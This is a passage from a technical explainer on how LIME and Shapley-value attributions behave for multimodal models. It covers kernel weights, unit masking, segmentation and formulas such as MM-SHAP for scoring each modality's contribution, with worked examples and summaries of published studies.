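A programmer could easily add masks that remove one modality and keep the other. Qin and colleagues suggest balancing the sampling across modalities as future work on their own method.

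### A kernel that counts units

LIME's kernel depends only on the share of units a mask keeps, whichever modality they come from. At the default width of 0.25, removing only the question gives

d = 1 − √(50/58) = 0.072, and weight = exp(−0.072² / 0.125) = 0.96.

Removing only the photograph gives

d = 1 − √(8/58) = 0.629, and weight = exp(−0.629² / 0.125) = 0.04.

The kernel therefore gives an input with no question a weight of 0.96, close to that of the original input and about 23 times that of an input with no photograph. Removing eight patches of sky results in the same weight, even though removing the question leaves a visual question answering model with no task.

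The difference comes from the number of units, so a finer or coarser segmentation changes it. In the table, the number of words stays at eight while the number of superpixels varies.

| Superpixels | Masks without a photograph: coin tosses | Masks without a photograph: text sampling | Weight if only the text is missing | Weight if only the photograph is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 11.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
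| 21 | 1 in 2 million | 4.7% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 1 in 10^15 | 2.0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 1 in 10^60 | 0.5% | 0.997 | 0.006 |

Text can have more features than the other modality. For a song with MusicLIME's 40 audio units and 100 different words in its lyrics, LIME's default kernel would give a weight of 0.83 to a sample with all the audio removed and 0.18 to one with all the lyrics removed. If a coin toss decided whether to keep each feature, in practice no sample would lose all of either modality.

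The sample weights vary with the software. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, which calls the ordinary LIME image explainer, sets the kernel width to 25 instead of 0.25. Since the cosine distance between masks is at most 1, every sample has a weight above 0.999, and the kernel has almost no effect. LIME's text explainer also has a default width of 25, but it multiplies the distances by 100, so the width is equivalent to 0.25.

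Another library, Xplique, uses Euclidean distance with a kernel width of 45 and draws only 150 samples by default. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of 58 units, more than half of all 150-sample runs would contain no mask that removes all the text.

Coin tosses hardly ever produce the samples with weights of 0.96 and 0.04, so the kernel matters less than the gap between those weights would imply. A typical mask that removes all the text keeps 25 superpixels and has a weight of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for a mask that keeps half of all 58 units. The kernel matters more under text sampling, which often produces nearly empty masks with very low weights. LEMON's kernel instead measures distance separately within each modality.

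### Selecting units one by one

Fifty-eight coefficients are a lot to read, so LIME often shows or fits only some of them. The LIME package keeps ten words by default for text, while its image explainer fits all superpixels and leaves the selection to the display. The original method of Ribeiro and colleagues selected units with the Lasso, a regression that adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values:

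λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₅₈|)

This kind of penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero. When the units switch on and off independently, it shrinks all coefficients by about the same amount and removes those smaller than that amount. It treats each unit separately, so it cannot keep or drop the photograph as a whole.

Suppose the photograph and the question each raise the output by 0.40, and each effect is spread evenly over the superpixels or words. Every superpixel then has a coefficient of 0.008 and every word has 0.05. A penalty that removes coefficients below 0.01 would drop the entire photograph. A list of the top ten units would include all eight words and only two superpixels, with those two chosen more or less by chance.

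The opposite can happen with a photograph that the model ignores. With the sampling error of about 0.013 estimated earlier for 1,000 masks, the largest of 50 coefficients that reflect only noise would typically be around 0.03. The penalty would not remove it, and the user would see a patch of an irrelevant image among the important units. More samples would fix this case but not the first one, where the coefficients are correct but small.

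### What it means for a unit to be absent

The mask marks every removed unit with a zero, but the explainer replaces superpixels and words in different ways. Some replacements remove more information than others, and some produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out square patches of photographs and had ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classify what remained. With half the patches missing at random, which is roughly what LIME's coin tosses produce, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions were already largely unrelated to the photograph once a quarter of the image was gone.

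The explanations were worse as well. The researchers ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the lists of top patches agreed hardly more than random lists would. They also hid the highest-ranked patches in an explanation and checked how soon the prediction changed. Hiding patches from the network's own explanation changed it about as quickly as hiding patches from another network's explanation or from a random list.

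A vision transformer did much better. It cuts the image into pieces called tokens, and Jain and colleagues left out the tokens for the missing patches. The network often kept its original answer, or gave a related one, even with large parts of the image gone. But leaving out tokens requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box explainer does not have. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing also reduced the problem, but a user explaining someone else's model cannot do that either.

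These results show that an image coefficient can partly measure the filling's effect on the model. The models tested were image classifiers without text, so the results do not establish how badly blank patches affect a current multimodal model.

Jain and colleagues regard words as easier to remove than parts of an image, which is true in that the remaining words can be joined together, while removing part of an image leaves a gap. But the resulting sentence may be strange. Without "umbrellas", the example question becomes "How many red are on this beach?" Without "How" and "many", it becomes "red umbrellas are on this beach?", which is a yes-or-no question, so the answer "2" becomes unlikely for a reason unrelated to evidence about umbrellas.

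The LIME package also has a setting that replaces the word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". This keeps the other words in position and marks where a word is missing, but few models will have been trained on text containing that string. Some text models were trained with a mask token, which is probably a more natural replacement for them. A word's coefficient can therefore depend on whether the word is deleted, replaced with the placeholder or replaced with a mask token.

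For tables of numbers, a feature counts as "absent" when its value falls in a different range from the original. By default, LIME sorts each column into quartiles and draws replacement values based on the training data. It records a one if the new value falls in the same quartile as the original and a zero otherwise. A patient's high blood pressure is thus "absent" when the sample has a normal or low value. That value is still information, and the model may treat it as evidence against a disease. A new value lands in the original quartile about a quarter of the time, so these units are on in about a quarter of the samples instead of half.

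Sound may be the easiest case. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) introduced audioLIME, the source of MusicLIME's audio units, and aimed for altered clips that "still sound like music". Songs without drums are much more common than photographs with grey patches. But randomly removing half of the 40 units will still make the sound cut in and out unusually.

If an umbrella patch and the word "red" both have a coefficient of 0.10, the output changed by the same average amount when LIME painted over the patch as when it deleted the word. The model may still have relied more on one than the other, because painting over the patch may have left the umbrella's outline visible, while deleting the word removed it completely.

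### How segmentation defines the units

Text already comes divided into words, but an algorithm such as quickshift has to divide a photograph into superpixels. These algorithms often cut one object into several pieces or join part of it to the background.

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replaced these algorithms with Segment Anything (SAM), a large model trained to outline objects. Their method, DSEG-LIME, builds the units in several steps:

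- SAM proposes segments from a grid of 32 by 32 points, and the method discards any segment smaller than 500 pixels.
- Where segments overlap, the method arranges them in a tree, so that a car is the parent of its doors and windscreen.
- It takes the segments at the top level of the tree and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest one.
- LIME then runs as usual on these segments.

If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the most important segments into their parts and runs LIME again. The surrogate is still linear, with one coefficient for each segment.

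The researchers compared DSEG-LIME with four conventional segmentation algorithms on 100 photographs, using the image classifier EfficientNetB4. They adjusted the algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments, about 21 per image, so that DSEG-LIME would not score better merely by having fewer segments. The results below are for ordinary LIME with each kind of segment.

| | DSEG-LIME | Four other algorithms |
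|---|---|---|
| Passed when the top segments were hidden (out of 100) | 72 | 33–44 |
| Passed when only the top segments were shown (out of 100) | 77 | 68–79 |
| Variation between repeated runs (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.011–0.012 |
| Size of the explanation (lower is more compact) | 0.17 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Average user rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 1.99–3.25 |

DSEG-LIME's large advantage is in the first row, where hiding the top segments was supposed to change the model's answer. Its explanations were the largest and so hid more of the image, which may account for part of the advantage. When only the top segments were visible, one of the older algorithms did slightly better. Another test removed segments one at a time and tracked the model's confidence, with lower scores being better. DSEG-LIME scored 1.12 with ordinary LIME, worse than two of the older algorithms at about 0.8, but 0.44 to 0.50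 with three other variants of LIME.

For the user ratings, 87 online participants each judged explanations of 20 images, and they chose DSEG-LIME's as the best about 60% of the time. People naturally prefer an outlined dog to fragments of one, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can seem intuitive without reflecting how the model works, so they also ran the other tests. They expect the method to do worse where finding meaningful segments takes specialist knowledge.

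Whole objects are probably better units for the beach photograph too. If one umbrella is one segment, its coefficient estimates the umbrella's effect on the model's output, which a person might want to know. Using whole objects also shortens the image's part of the flat list. With 21 segments instead of 50, an input without the photograph would have a kernel weight of 0.16 instead of 0.04, even though the model, photograph and question are the same. Segmentation can therefore also change any score for a whole modality computed from the coefficients.

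Some image properties are not confined to particular segments. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every part of such a photograph has the tone, so a list of important parts cannot show that the model is responding to it, however well the segments follow the objects.

### The case for a flat list

The main advantage of a flat list is its simplicity. It can include anything the explainer can switch on and off, and adding a modality requires only a way to divide it into units and a way to remove them. The LIME survey by Knab and colleagues describes the same basic procedure for images, text and tables, and MusicLIME extended it to songs with little change to the surrogate. The user needs one set of samples and one regression, and doesn't have to set how much each modality counts.

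A flat list also avoids having to decide what the modalities are, which is not always obvious. A photograph of a street sign contains text. A song's vocals contain its lyrics, so when MusicLIME deletes a word from the text, the word may still be audible. A method that scores "audio" against "lyrics" would have to assign the sung words to one or the other. A flat list can give the written word and the vocal segment separate coefficients and leave the interpretation to the user.

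Another benefit of treating superpixels and words alike is that every coefficient is measured in the same terms, such as a change in probability. A user can see the umbrella patch and the word "many" in one ranking, which does not depend on any prior opinion about whether images matter more than text. Someone debugging a single prediction may find it more useful to know that the model relied on a red towel than to have a figure for the whole photograph.

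Equal treatment of units is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the modality with more units has more influence on the kernel and is much less likely to have all its units removed from a sample. A photograph split into 50 superpixels counts for more than six times as much as an eight-word question, and it has 50 superpixels only because of a setting in the segmentation program.

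## Adding coefficients up into a score for each modality

LIME returns 58 coefficients for the beach example, 50 of them for the photograph's superpixels. The obvious way to score the whole photograph is to combine those 50. In this approach, called post-hoc aggregation, the user computes a modality score from the finished coefficients. The user has to choose a formula, and common formulas can give very different scores for the same coefficients.

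Most published modality scores combine Shapley values instead of LIME coefficients. The same formulas work for both, and so do most of the objections.

### Four rules

Let bⱼ be the coefficient of unit j, and let K be the number of units in a modality. The sums below run over the units of that modality.

- Signed sum: Σ bⱼ. If the effects of the units simply add up, this is how far the output would fall without the modality.
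- Share of absolute mass: Σ |bⱼ|, divided by the same sum over the units of all modalities. It measures how much of the surrogate's total effect, upwards or downwards, comes from this modality's units.
- Euclidean norm: √(Σ bⱼ²). Large coefficients count for more than small ones, so the norm suits a user who wants to know whether a modality contains any strong evidence.
- Mean per unit: Σ |bⱼ| / K. This is the effect of a typical unit, which might interest someone deciding whether to give a model more frames of a video.

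Dividing each modality's norm or mean by the total over all modalities turns it into a share.

The rules give different results even in easy cases. In the earlier example, the photograph and the question each raise the output by 0.40, spread evenly over 50 superpixels and eight words respectively. The signed sums are equal, and the photograph has 50% of the absolute mass. Its norm is 0.057 against 0.141 for the question, giving it a 29% share. Its mean is 0.008 against 0.05, giving it a 14% share.

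Signed and absolute sums differ when a modality has both positive and negative coefficients. Suppose one image patch has a coefficient of 0.5, another has −0.3, and a word has 0.2. The signed sums are 0.2 for the image and 0.2 for the text, but the image has 80% of the absolute total. Both results are reasonable, because the image and the word have the same net effect on the output, but the image's individual effects are larger in total.

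Signed sums are easy to interpret but hard to present as percentages. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) calculated signed Shapley values for video, audio and text, each treated as a whole, using a model's accuracy as the output. For seven of the ten models, the value for audio was negative, meaning that accuracy was lower on average with clean audio than with corrupted audio. The benchmark gives no percentages for those models. For Gemini 2.0, the values on synthetic data were 0.07 for video, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text, which would give shares of 88%, −300% and 313%.

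Qin and colleagues use the Euclidean norm to rank modalities. In their clinical experiment, however, they report each modality's share of the coefficient mass. Over 24 predictions, the shares averaged 68% for the chest X-ray, 26% for the clinical text and 6% for vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers suggest normalising the coefficients within each modality before computing such shares, so that differences in scale matter less.

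### Testing the rules on simple models

Suppose a model answers "yes" only if the word "umbrellas" and all p superpixels of an umbrella are present. With a wide kernel, each of these p + 1 units gets a coefficient of 1/2^p, by the halving rule for shape detectors, and every other unit gets zero. Removing either the photograph or the question takes the output from 1 to 0, so a score that divides credit between them should presumably give each half.

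| Superpixels covering the umbrella (p) | Signed sums: image, text | Image's share of absolute mass | Image's share by norm | Image's share by mean, relevant units only | Image's share by mean, all 58 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25 | 67% | 59% | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.06 | 80% | 67% | 50% | 39% |
| 8 | 0.03, 0.004 | 89% | 74% | 50% | 56% |

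The image's share of absolute mass is p/(p + 1), so it grows as the segmentation cuts the umbrella into more pieces, even though the model and its input stay the same. The norm grows more slowly, because it depends on √p. Switching to Shapley values leaves all the shares in the table unchanged, because each relevant unit gets 1/(p + 1).

The mean gives the right answer if it covers only the relevant units. But a user rarely knows in advance which those are, and the mean over all 50 superpixels and eight words also depends on p. At p = 8, the signed sums are close to zero for both modalities, although the model needs both. With Shapley values, the signed sums would at least add up to 1.

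The next model is one for which the total is right and the mean is wrong. Its input is the beach photograph with the two-word question "Any umbrellas?", and its output is

0.5 × (umbrella superpixel present) + 0.5 × (word "umbrellas" present).

The model is linear, so the two coefficients are 0.5 each and all others are zero. The signed sum, the absolute share and the norm all give the two modalities equal scores. But the mean is 0.5/50 = 0.01 for the image and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the text, so the image's share is about 4%. The other 49 superpixels may show only sand. If the user cropped the photograph to ten superpixels, the image's share would rise to 17%. If the segmentation program divided the sand more finely, for a total of 200 superpixels, the share would fall to 1%.

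The coefficients in both examples so far were exact. In practice they contain sampling noise, and taking absolute values makes this noise look like importance. Suppose a model ignores the photograph and relies on one of the eight words, which has a coefficient of 1. The other 57 coefficients should be zero but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, which would be typical for about 400 masks by the earlier estimate.

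The average absolute value of such an error is 0.02 × √(2/π), or about 0.016. The expected masses are then about

image: 50 × 0.016 = 0.80

text: 1 + 7 × 0.016 = 1.11

The photograph gets about 42% of the total when absolute coefficients are summed, though the model does not use it. The norm gives it only about 12%, because squaring shrinks small errors relative to the coefficient of 1. The mean gives it about 10%. Only the signed sum is correct on average, since positive and negative errors cancel. In a single explanation, however, the photograph's signed sum would typically be off by about 0.14.

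Using more masks reduces the problem, but slowly. Four times as many masks lower the photograph's absolute share to about 27%, and 16 times as many lower it to 16%. If the user instead runs LIME 16 times and averages the signed coefficients before taking absolute values, the share is again about 16%. Computing the share for each run and then averaging the 16 shares leaves it at about 42%. Qin and colleagues suggest reporting the median of either the shares or the coefficients over repeated runs, but the two are not equivalent.

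### MM-SHAP

The best-known modality score based on absolute mass is MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank designed for models that take an image and a text. It adds up the absolute Shapley values φ of the text tokens and divides by the total for both modalities:

T-SHAP = Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|)

The image's score, V-SHAP, is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs because they want to measure whether a token is active, whichever way it moves the prediction.

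They mask text by replacing words with a mask token, and mask an image patch by setting its pixels to zero. They divide the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer, so that both modalities have similar numbers of units. Most of their images had 16 patches. Matching the counts prevents a modality from getting a higher score simply because it has more units, but the score still depends on how many patches happen to cover an object, as with the umbrella.

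Parcalabescu and Frank applied the score to CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF with extra training for different tasks. ALBEF encodes the image and the text separately, then combines them in further layers. In most of the tests, the models judged whether a caption matched a photograph. Captions in the VALSE benchmark have at most one wrong phrase, while the tests on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, also included captions taken from other photographs.

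| Text's share (T-SHAP) | VALSE, correct captions | MSCOCO, correct captions | MSCOCO, random captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (MSCOCO) | 60.9% | 63.4% | 54.3% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (Flickr30k) | 60.6% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| ALBEF, locating described objects | 56.0% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| ALBEF, question answering | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.8% |

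They concluded that CLIP is balanced, LXMERT relies more on the image and ALBEF relies more on the text. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models generally rely more on images or text, and these results suggest that it depends on the model. Scores for individual examples varied considerably around the averages, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

The score can also differ a lot from the effect of removing a modality. On visual question answering, LXMERT was right 72.5% of the time with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. Its T-SHAP was 51.5%, a nearly even split between text and image. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the accuracies reflect the task more than the model, since a question beginning "How many" already shows that the answer should be a number. Their objection to using accuracy is fair, but it does not establish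 that 51.5% is the right figure.

Parcalabescu and Frank justify adding up token scores by the properties of Shapley values. Attention weights and gradients are only indirect signs of what influenced an output, while Shapley values divide up the change in the output. Tokens with equal contributions get equal values, and a token that never changes the output gets zero. Values for separate games also add up, which they cite as a reason for averaging scores over a data set. They treat image and text tokens alike when drawing masks, so that the method first divides the credit fairly among tokens and then groups it by modality.

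This argument supports signed sums better than MM-SHAP. MM-SHAP uses absolute values, which no longer sum to the change in the output. For example, if the values are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the output rises by 0.4, but the absolute values total 1.0. The additivity of Shapley values also does not carry over to ratios of absolute values. An average T-SHAP may still be a useful summary, but it needs a separate justification.

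Noise is also a concern, because Parcalabescu and Frank draw only 2p + 1 masks for an input with p units, or about 81 for a typical MSCOCO caption with its image. They acknowledge that this makes individual scores approximate, and they use ten times as many masks for the examples they illustrate. They consider the smaller number sufficient for whole data sets because the fluctuations "average out". This is true of errors in the signed values, but not of errors in the absolute values, as the example with the ignored photograph showed.

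Pure noise would give a T-SHAP of about 50% if there were equal numbers of patches and words, with errors of similar size. A score like CLIP's can therefore mean balanced use of the two modalities, noisy estimates or both. Noise cannot easily explain why LXMERT's score rises from 35.5% to 62.8% when the caption no longer matches the image, so the score does respond to something in the model's behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank found that T-SHAP stayed fairly stable across the parts of VALSE while accuracy varied widely. They count this stability in T-SHAP's favour, though a constant contribution from noise would also make a score more stable.

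In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) object that MM-SHAP keeps only overall proportions, discards the direction of effects and the interactions between modalities, and is sensitive to artefacts of masking. Their alternative method uses the model's internal representations, so it does not work for a black box. It estimates how much information about the output comes from the image alone, from the text alone, from either one, and only from both together. But the final score is each modality's share of the image-alone and text-alone amounts, so it also leaves out interactions. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, neither input is informative alone, and the score would be zero divided by zero.

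### Total and average scores for video

The choice between totals and means matters more for videos, because a model may receive ten frames or several hundred. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, calculated both for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word as one unit, and the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities.

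Their Modality Contribution is each modality's share of the total absolute Shapley value. A modality with many units can get a high total from many small values, so they also introduced a Per-Feature Contribution, which divides each modality's mean absolute Shapley value by the sum of the means for all three modalities. They used 5,000 masks per question and 50 or 60 questions from each of four data sets, and the experiments took about 7,200 GPU hours.

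The two scores differ most for models that receive many frames. The table shows the results for video on EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The last column comes from a separate test in which Pollard and Wray masked the whole video.

| Model | Frames | Video's share of total | Video's per-feature share | Change in accuracy without video |
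|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 31% | 0 points |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | −14 points |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | −18 points |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | −26 points |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | −10 points |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | −26 points |

If a model used the three modalities equally, each would score 33%. Pollard and Wray conclude that models under-use video as a whole and consistently undervalue single frames compared with words. The table gives some support to the first conclusion, since the video's total share is below a third for every model. But VideoLLaMA3 used the video heavily on another data set, where videos were about an hour long.

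The second conclusion is weaker because neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing, and if 128 frames share the credit that ten would have had, each gets less. For LongVA, 12% of the absolute mass goes to the video, 13% to the question and 75% to the answer options. The questions average 24 words and the answer options 109. Dividing each share by its number of frames or words, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%, reproduces the video's per-feature share of about 7%. If the same 12% had come from ten frames, that share would be about 50%.

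The table compares different models, so it cannot show what would happen if one model received more frames. The longer-context models are also newer and mostly more accurate. Still, the arithmetic alone could produce most of the decline in the per-feature score.

In the masking test for LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, masking the question raised accuracy by four points (two of the 50 questions), while masking the video lowered it by 26 points. Yet the question had a higher per-feature share than the video, 36% compared with 16%. The total shares were 15% for both, so they didn't reflect this difference either. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance, but a difference this large suggests that neither score predicts well what the model can do without a modality.

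Pollard and Wray also added up to 20 wrong answer options to each question. The per-feature scores of the video and the question rose, and that of the answers fell. Some of this may again be an effect of averaging, since the added options contain many words that matter little and so lower the mean. The masking test partly supports a real change. With ten added options, removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 points instead of 26, but on the hour-long videos the drop was 15 points instead of 20.

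### Speech and music

Speech recognition is a convenient test because researchers can make one modality less useful by adding noise to it. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) studied six models that transcribe speech from an audio recording and a video of the speaker's lips. They used 2,000 masks to calculate Shapley values for the log-probability of each piece of text the model produced, then took the audio's share of the summed absolute values.

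Three of the models received audio and video at the same rate. In Whisper-Flamingo, the audio had twice as many time steps as the video, so the researchers masked audio steps in pairs to avoid favouring the more finely divided modality.

On clean speech from TED talks, most of the models had an audio share of 63 to 73%. When the researchers added babble ten decibels louder than the speech, the share fell to between 38 and 46%. Auto-AVSR was the exception, with a share of about 57% at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to the model combining the two streams with fixed weights, regardless of sound quality.

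Results for three of the models were also as expected on recordings from BBC programmes. Llama-AVSR's audio share fell from 65.4% on clean speech to 46.0% in heavy noise, and Omni-AVSR's fell from 59.9% to 42.7%, while Auto-AVSR's hardly changed, from 56.5% to 55.3%. Whisper-Flamingo behaved very differently on these recordings, with audio shares of 94.7% on clean speech and 88.3% in heavy noise. The researchers think its video encoder, which had been trained on the TED talks, did not suit the new recordings. If so, the score reflected a real difference in how useful the video was to the model.

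Cappellazzo and colleagues describe the audio shares in heavy noise as surprisingly high and as evidence of a persistent bias towards audio. They may be right, but taking absolute values could also raise a low audio share, because with equal numbers of units in both streams, sampling errors would tend to pull the share towards 50%. They got similar results with two ways of estimating Shapley values, which is reassuring about the sampling, but absolute values would affect both in the same direction. Using fewer masks made their estimates more variable, especially in heavy noise.

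The change in audio share between conditions is easier to trust than the share in any one condition. Errors of this kind could move an audio share from 70% towards 50% but not below it, so they can't fully explain why most models' audio shares fell below 50% in heavy noise.

The scores for clean speech also differ from the results of removing a whole modality. Video had roughly 27 to 37% of the absolute mass in most models, yet removing it barely changed the number of transcription errors. Removing audio raised the error rate of most models by a factor of ten to a hundred. One explanation is that lip movements help when some of the audio is missing, as it is in most of the masked samples, but add little when the audio is complete. If so, video's share describes its role in the masked samples reasonably well but overstates its role in ordinary use.

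Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, adapted MM-SHAP to language models that answer questions about recordings. They divided each recording into as many segments as the text had tokens, so a ten-second clip with a 100-token question would have segments of a tenth of a second. They masked segments by silencing them. They tested two models on multiple-choice questions from the MuChoMusic benchmark, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

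| | Accuracy, with example | Accuracy, without | Audio share, with example | Audio share, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 44% | 47% | 23% | 21% |
| MU-LLaMA | 30% | 32% | 50% | 47% |

The more accurate model had the lower audio share. Morais and Fuentes conclude that using the modalities evenly does not guarantee good performance, and they found no difference in audio share between right and wrong answers. The task mattered more, as Qwen-Audio's average audio share rose to 0.73 (printed in the paper as "0.73%") when they asked it to describe the clips instead.

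They then examined 13 questions about single sound events, such as a bell, whose position in the recording they could mark by hand. In Qwen-Audio, the positive values often fell where the sound occurred, although the audio values were generally much smaller than the text values. The model could therefore have a low audio share and still use the recording, perhaps because it needed only a short part of it.

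MU-LLaMA's values were spread across the recording, and the negative ones were as strong as the positive ones. All of them count towards its audio share of 50%. With equal numbers of segments and words, noise would also produce a share near 50%, and the model's accuracy was not far above the 25% that guessing among four options would give. It is hard to tell from the score whether MU-LLaMA was using the audio or only reacting to gaps in it.

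Because the length of the audio segments depends on the length of the text, removing the worked example shortens the text and makes the segments longer. The two columns of audio shares therefore differ in segment length as well as in prompt. Morais and Fuentes acknowledge this problem, and add that the segments may be too short to contain anything a listener would recognise.

### Models trained to use one modality

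For most models, nobody knows the correct modality score. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training classifiers for which it is known. Each input combined a picture of a handwritten digit with a text containing another number, chosen independently. One classifier learned to report the digit in the picture, with 95.4% accuracy, and another learned to report the number in the text, with 100% accuracy.

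The researchers then used several methods to explain 100 predictions of each classifier, and did this three times. A method scored a hit if it gave the larger share to the modality the classifier needed.

| | Image classifier: image's share | Hits | Text classifier: text's share | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28% | 64.6% | 97% |
| KernelSHAP, aggregated by modality | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40% |
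| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |

MM-SHAP tended to score the text higher for both classifiers, and KernelSHAP, the regression version of SHAP, tended to score the image higher for both. Each was nearly always right about one classifier and usually wrong about the other. InterSHAP, which calculates effects for whole modalities and keeps their interaction separate, was right about both.

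The aggregated scores moved in the right direction. MM-SHAP gave the text about 10 percentage points more when the classifier used it, and KernelSHAP gave the image about 11 points more. The ideal difference was 100 points. Comparing two models with the same method may therefore be informative even when the percentages are badly wrong, as long as the units and the number of masks stay the same.

The errors may come from sampling noise. They may also arise because the image classifier was never trained on masked text, so masking might change its output even though the number in the text is irrelevant to its task. In that case, the text's Shapley values would measure real effects of masking, and more samples would not remove them.

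Some of the scores also did poorly at detecting shortcuts. Hasić and colleagues trained other classifiers on data with planted clues, such as a small marker in the corner of a picture, and checked whether predictions that relied on the clue had unusual modality scores. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, MM-SHAP scored 0.44 on the digits and 0.36 on radiology cases. KernelSHAP scored 0.77 and 0.66, and InterSHAP 0.985 and 1.00. The tests used at most 15 inputs per group, and the researchers were promoting their own method, which did about as well as InterSHAP.

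*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) computes a score for each modality separately instead of relying on the sum of its token scores. It masks the image, the text and then both, measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls each time, and uses Shapley values to divide the total drop between the two modalities. It then rescales the token scores so that the totals for image and text are in the same proportion, which leaves the ranking of tokens within each modality unchanged.

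A user could apply the same correction to LIME coefficients with three more queries to the black box. For the model that needs both the word "umbrellas" and the whole umbrella, the correction would give the photograph and the question 50% each, whether the umbrella covers one superpixel or eight.

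## What adding up can and cannot recover

The signed sum has the clearest meaning of the formulas for turning coefficients into a modality score, because it estimates how far the output would fall without the modality. The estimate is exact for some models but badly wrong for others, and no other formula applied to the same coefficients can correct it.

### When the sum is exact

The simplest case is a model whose output is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each unit present:

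output = a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + a₅₈z₅₈

Removing the photograph lowers the output by a₁ + … + a₅₀, no matter how many words of the question are present. LIME recovers each of these terms at any kernel width, so the photograph's coefficients add up to this drop.

Shapley values give the correct total under a weaker condition than LIME needs. If the output is an image score plus a text score, the Shapley values of the superpixels add up to the whole rise in the image score, however that score depends on the superpixels. LIME's coefficients may not. For example, if the image score rises from 0 to 1 only when all four pieces of an umbrella are present, the Shapley values total 1, while LIME's coefficients with a wide kernel total 0.5. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) call scores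 made by summing over a group "trivial" explainers. Under the same condition, that the model is additive across groups, they prove that two common versions of the Shapley value give the same totals for independent groups.

A less obvious case is any pair of units, even if they interact strongly. Hold all the other units fixed, and let the output be A with neither unit present, B with only the first, C with only the second and D with both. With a wide kernel, each coefficient is the unit's average effect with the other one on and off:

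first unit: ½(B − A) + ½(D − C)

second unit: ½(C − A) + ½(D − B)

Adding the two lines cancels B and C and leaves D − A, the effect of switching both units on together. This holds for every setting of the other units, so it also holds on average. In the umbrella example, the coefficients of 0.30 and 0.50 add up to the full rise of 0.80, although half of that rise is an interaction.

*Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) gives this result and a version for units kept with probabilities other than ½. If an explainer keeps the two units with probabilities p and q, the sum of the coefficients falls short of the joint effect by (1 − p − q) times their interaction. The error disappears at p = q = ½. LIME for tables keeps each unit in only about a quarter of the samples, so for a model that needs two particular columns, the wide-kernel coefficients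 are about 0.25 each and total about 0.5, though the joint effect is 1. A narrow kernel also breaks the result, as in the umbrella example, where the default kernel's coefficients of 0.50 and 0.70 add up to 1.20.

Even an exact sum describes an average over masks that lack about half of the other units. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the input contains both a particular umbrella patch and the word "umbrellas", and 0 otherwise. The photograph's coefficients sum to 0.5, because the patch has no effect in the half of the masks that lack the word. Removing the photograph from the original input, however, lowers the output by 1.

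### Three or more units

If a model outputs 1 when all p units of a group are present and 0 otherwise, switching on the whole group raises the output by 1. With a wide kernel, each unit's coefficient is 1/2^(p−1), so the coefficients sum to p/2^(p−1). This sum equals the true change of 1 for groups of one or two units, but it shrinks quickly as the group grows and is only about 0.02 for ten units.

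Marichal and Mathonet also give a formula for the missing part:

joint effect = sum of coefficients + ¼ × (three-unit interactions) + 1/16 × (five-unit interactions) + …

A three-unit interaction is how much the interaction between two units changes when a third is switched on, averaged over the settings of all the other units. Larger interactions are defined the same way.

| Units that must all be present | Sum of coefficients | Part from three-unit interactions | Part from five-unit interactions | Joint effect |
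|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 1 |

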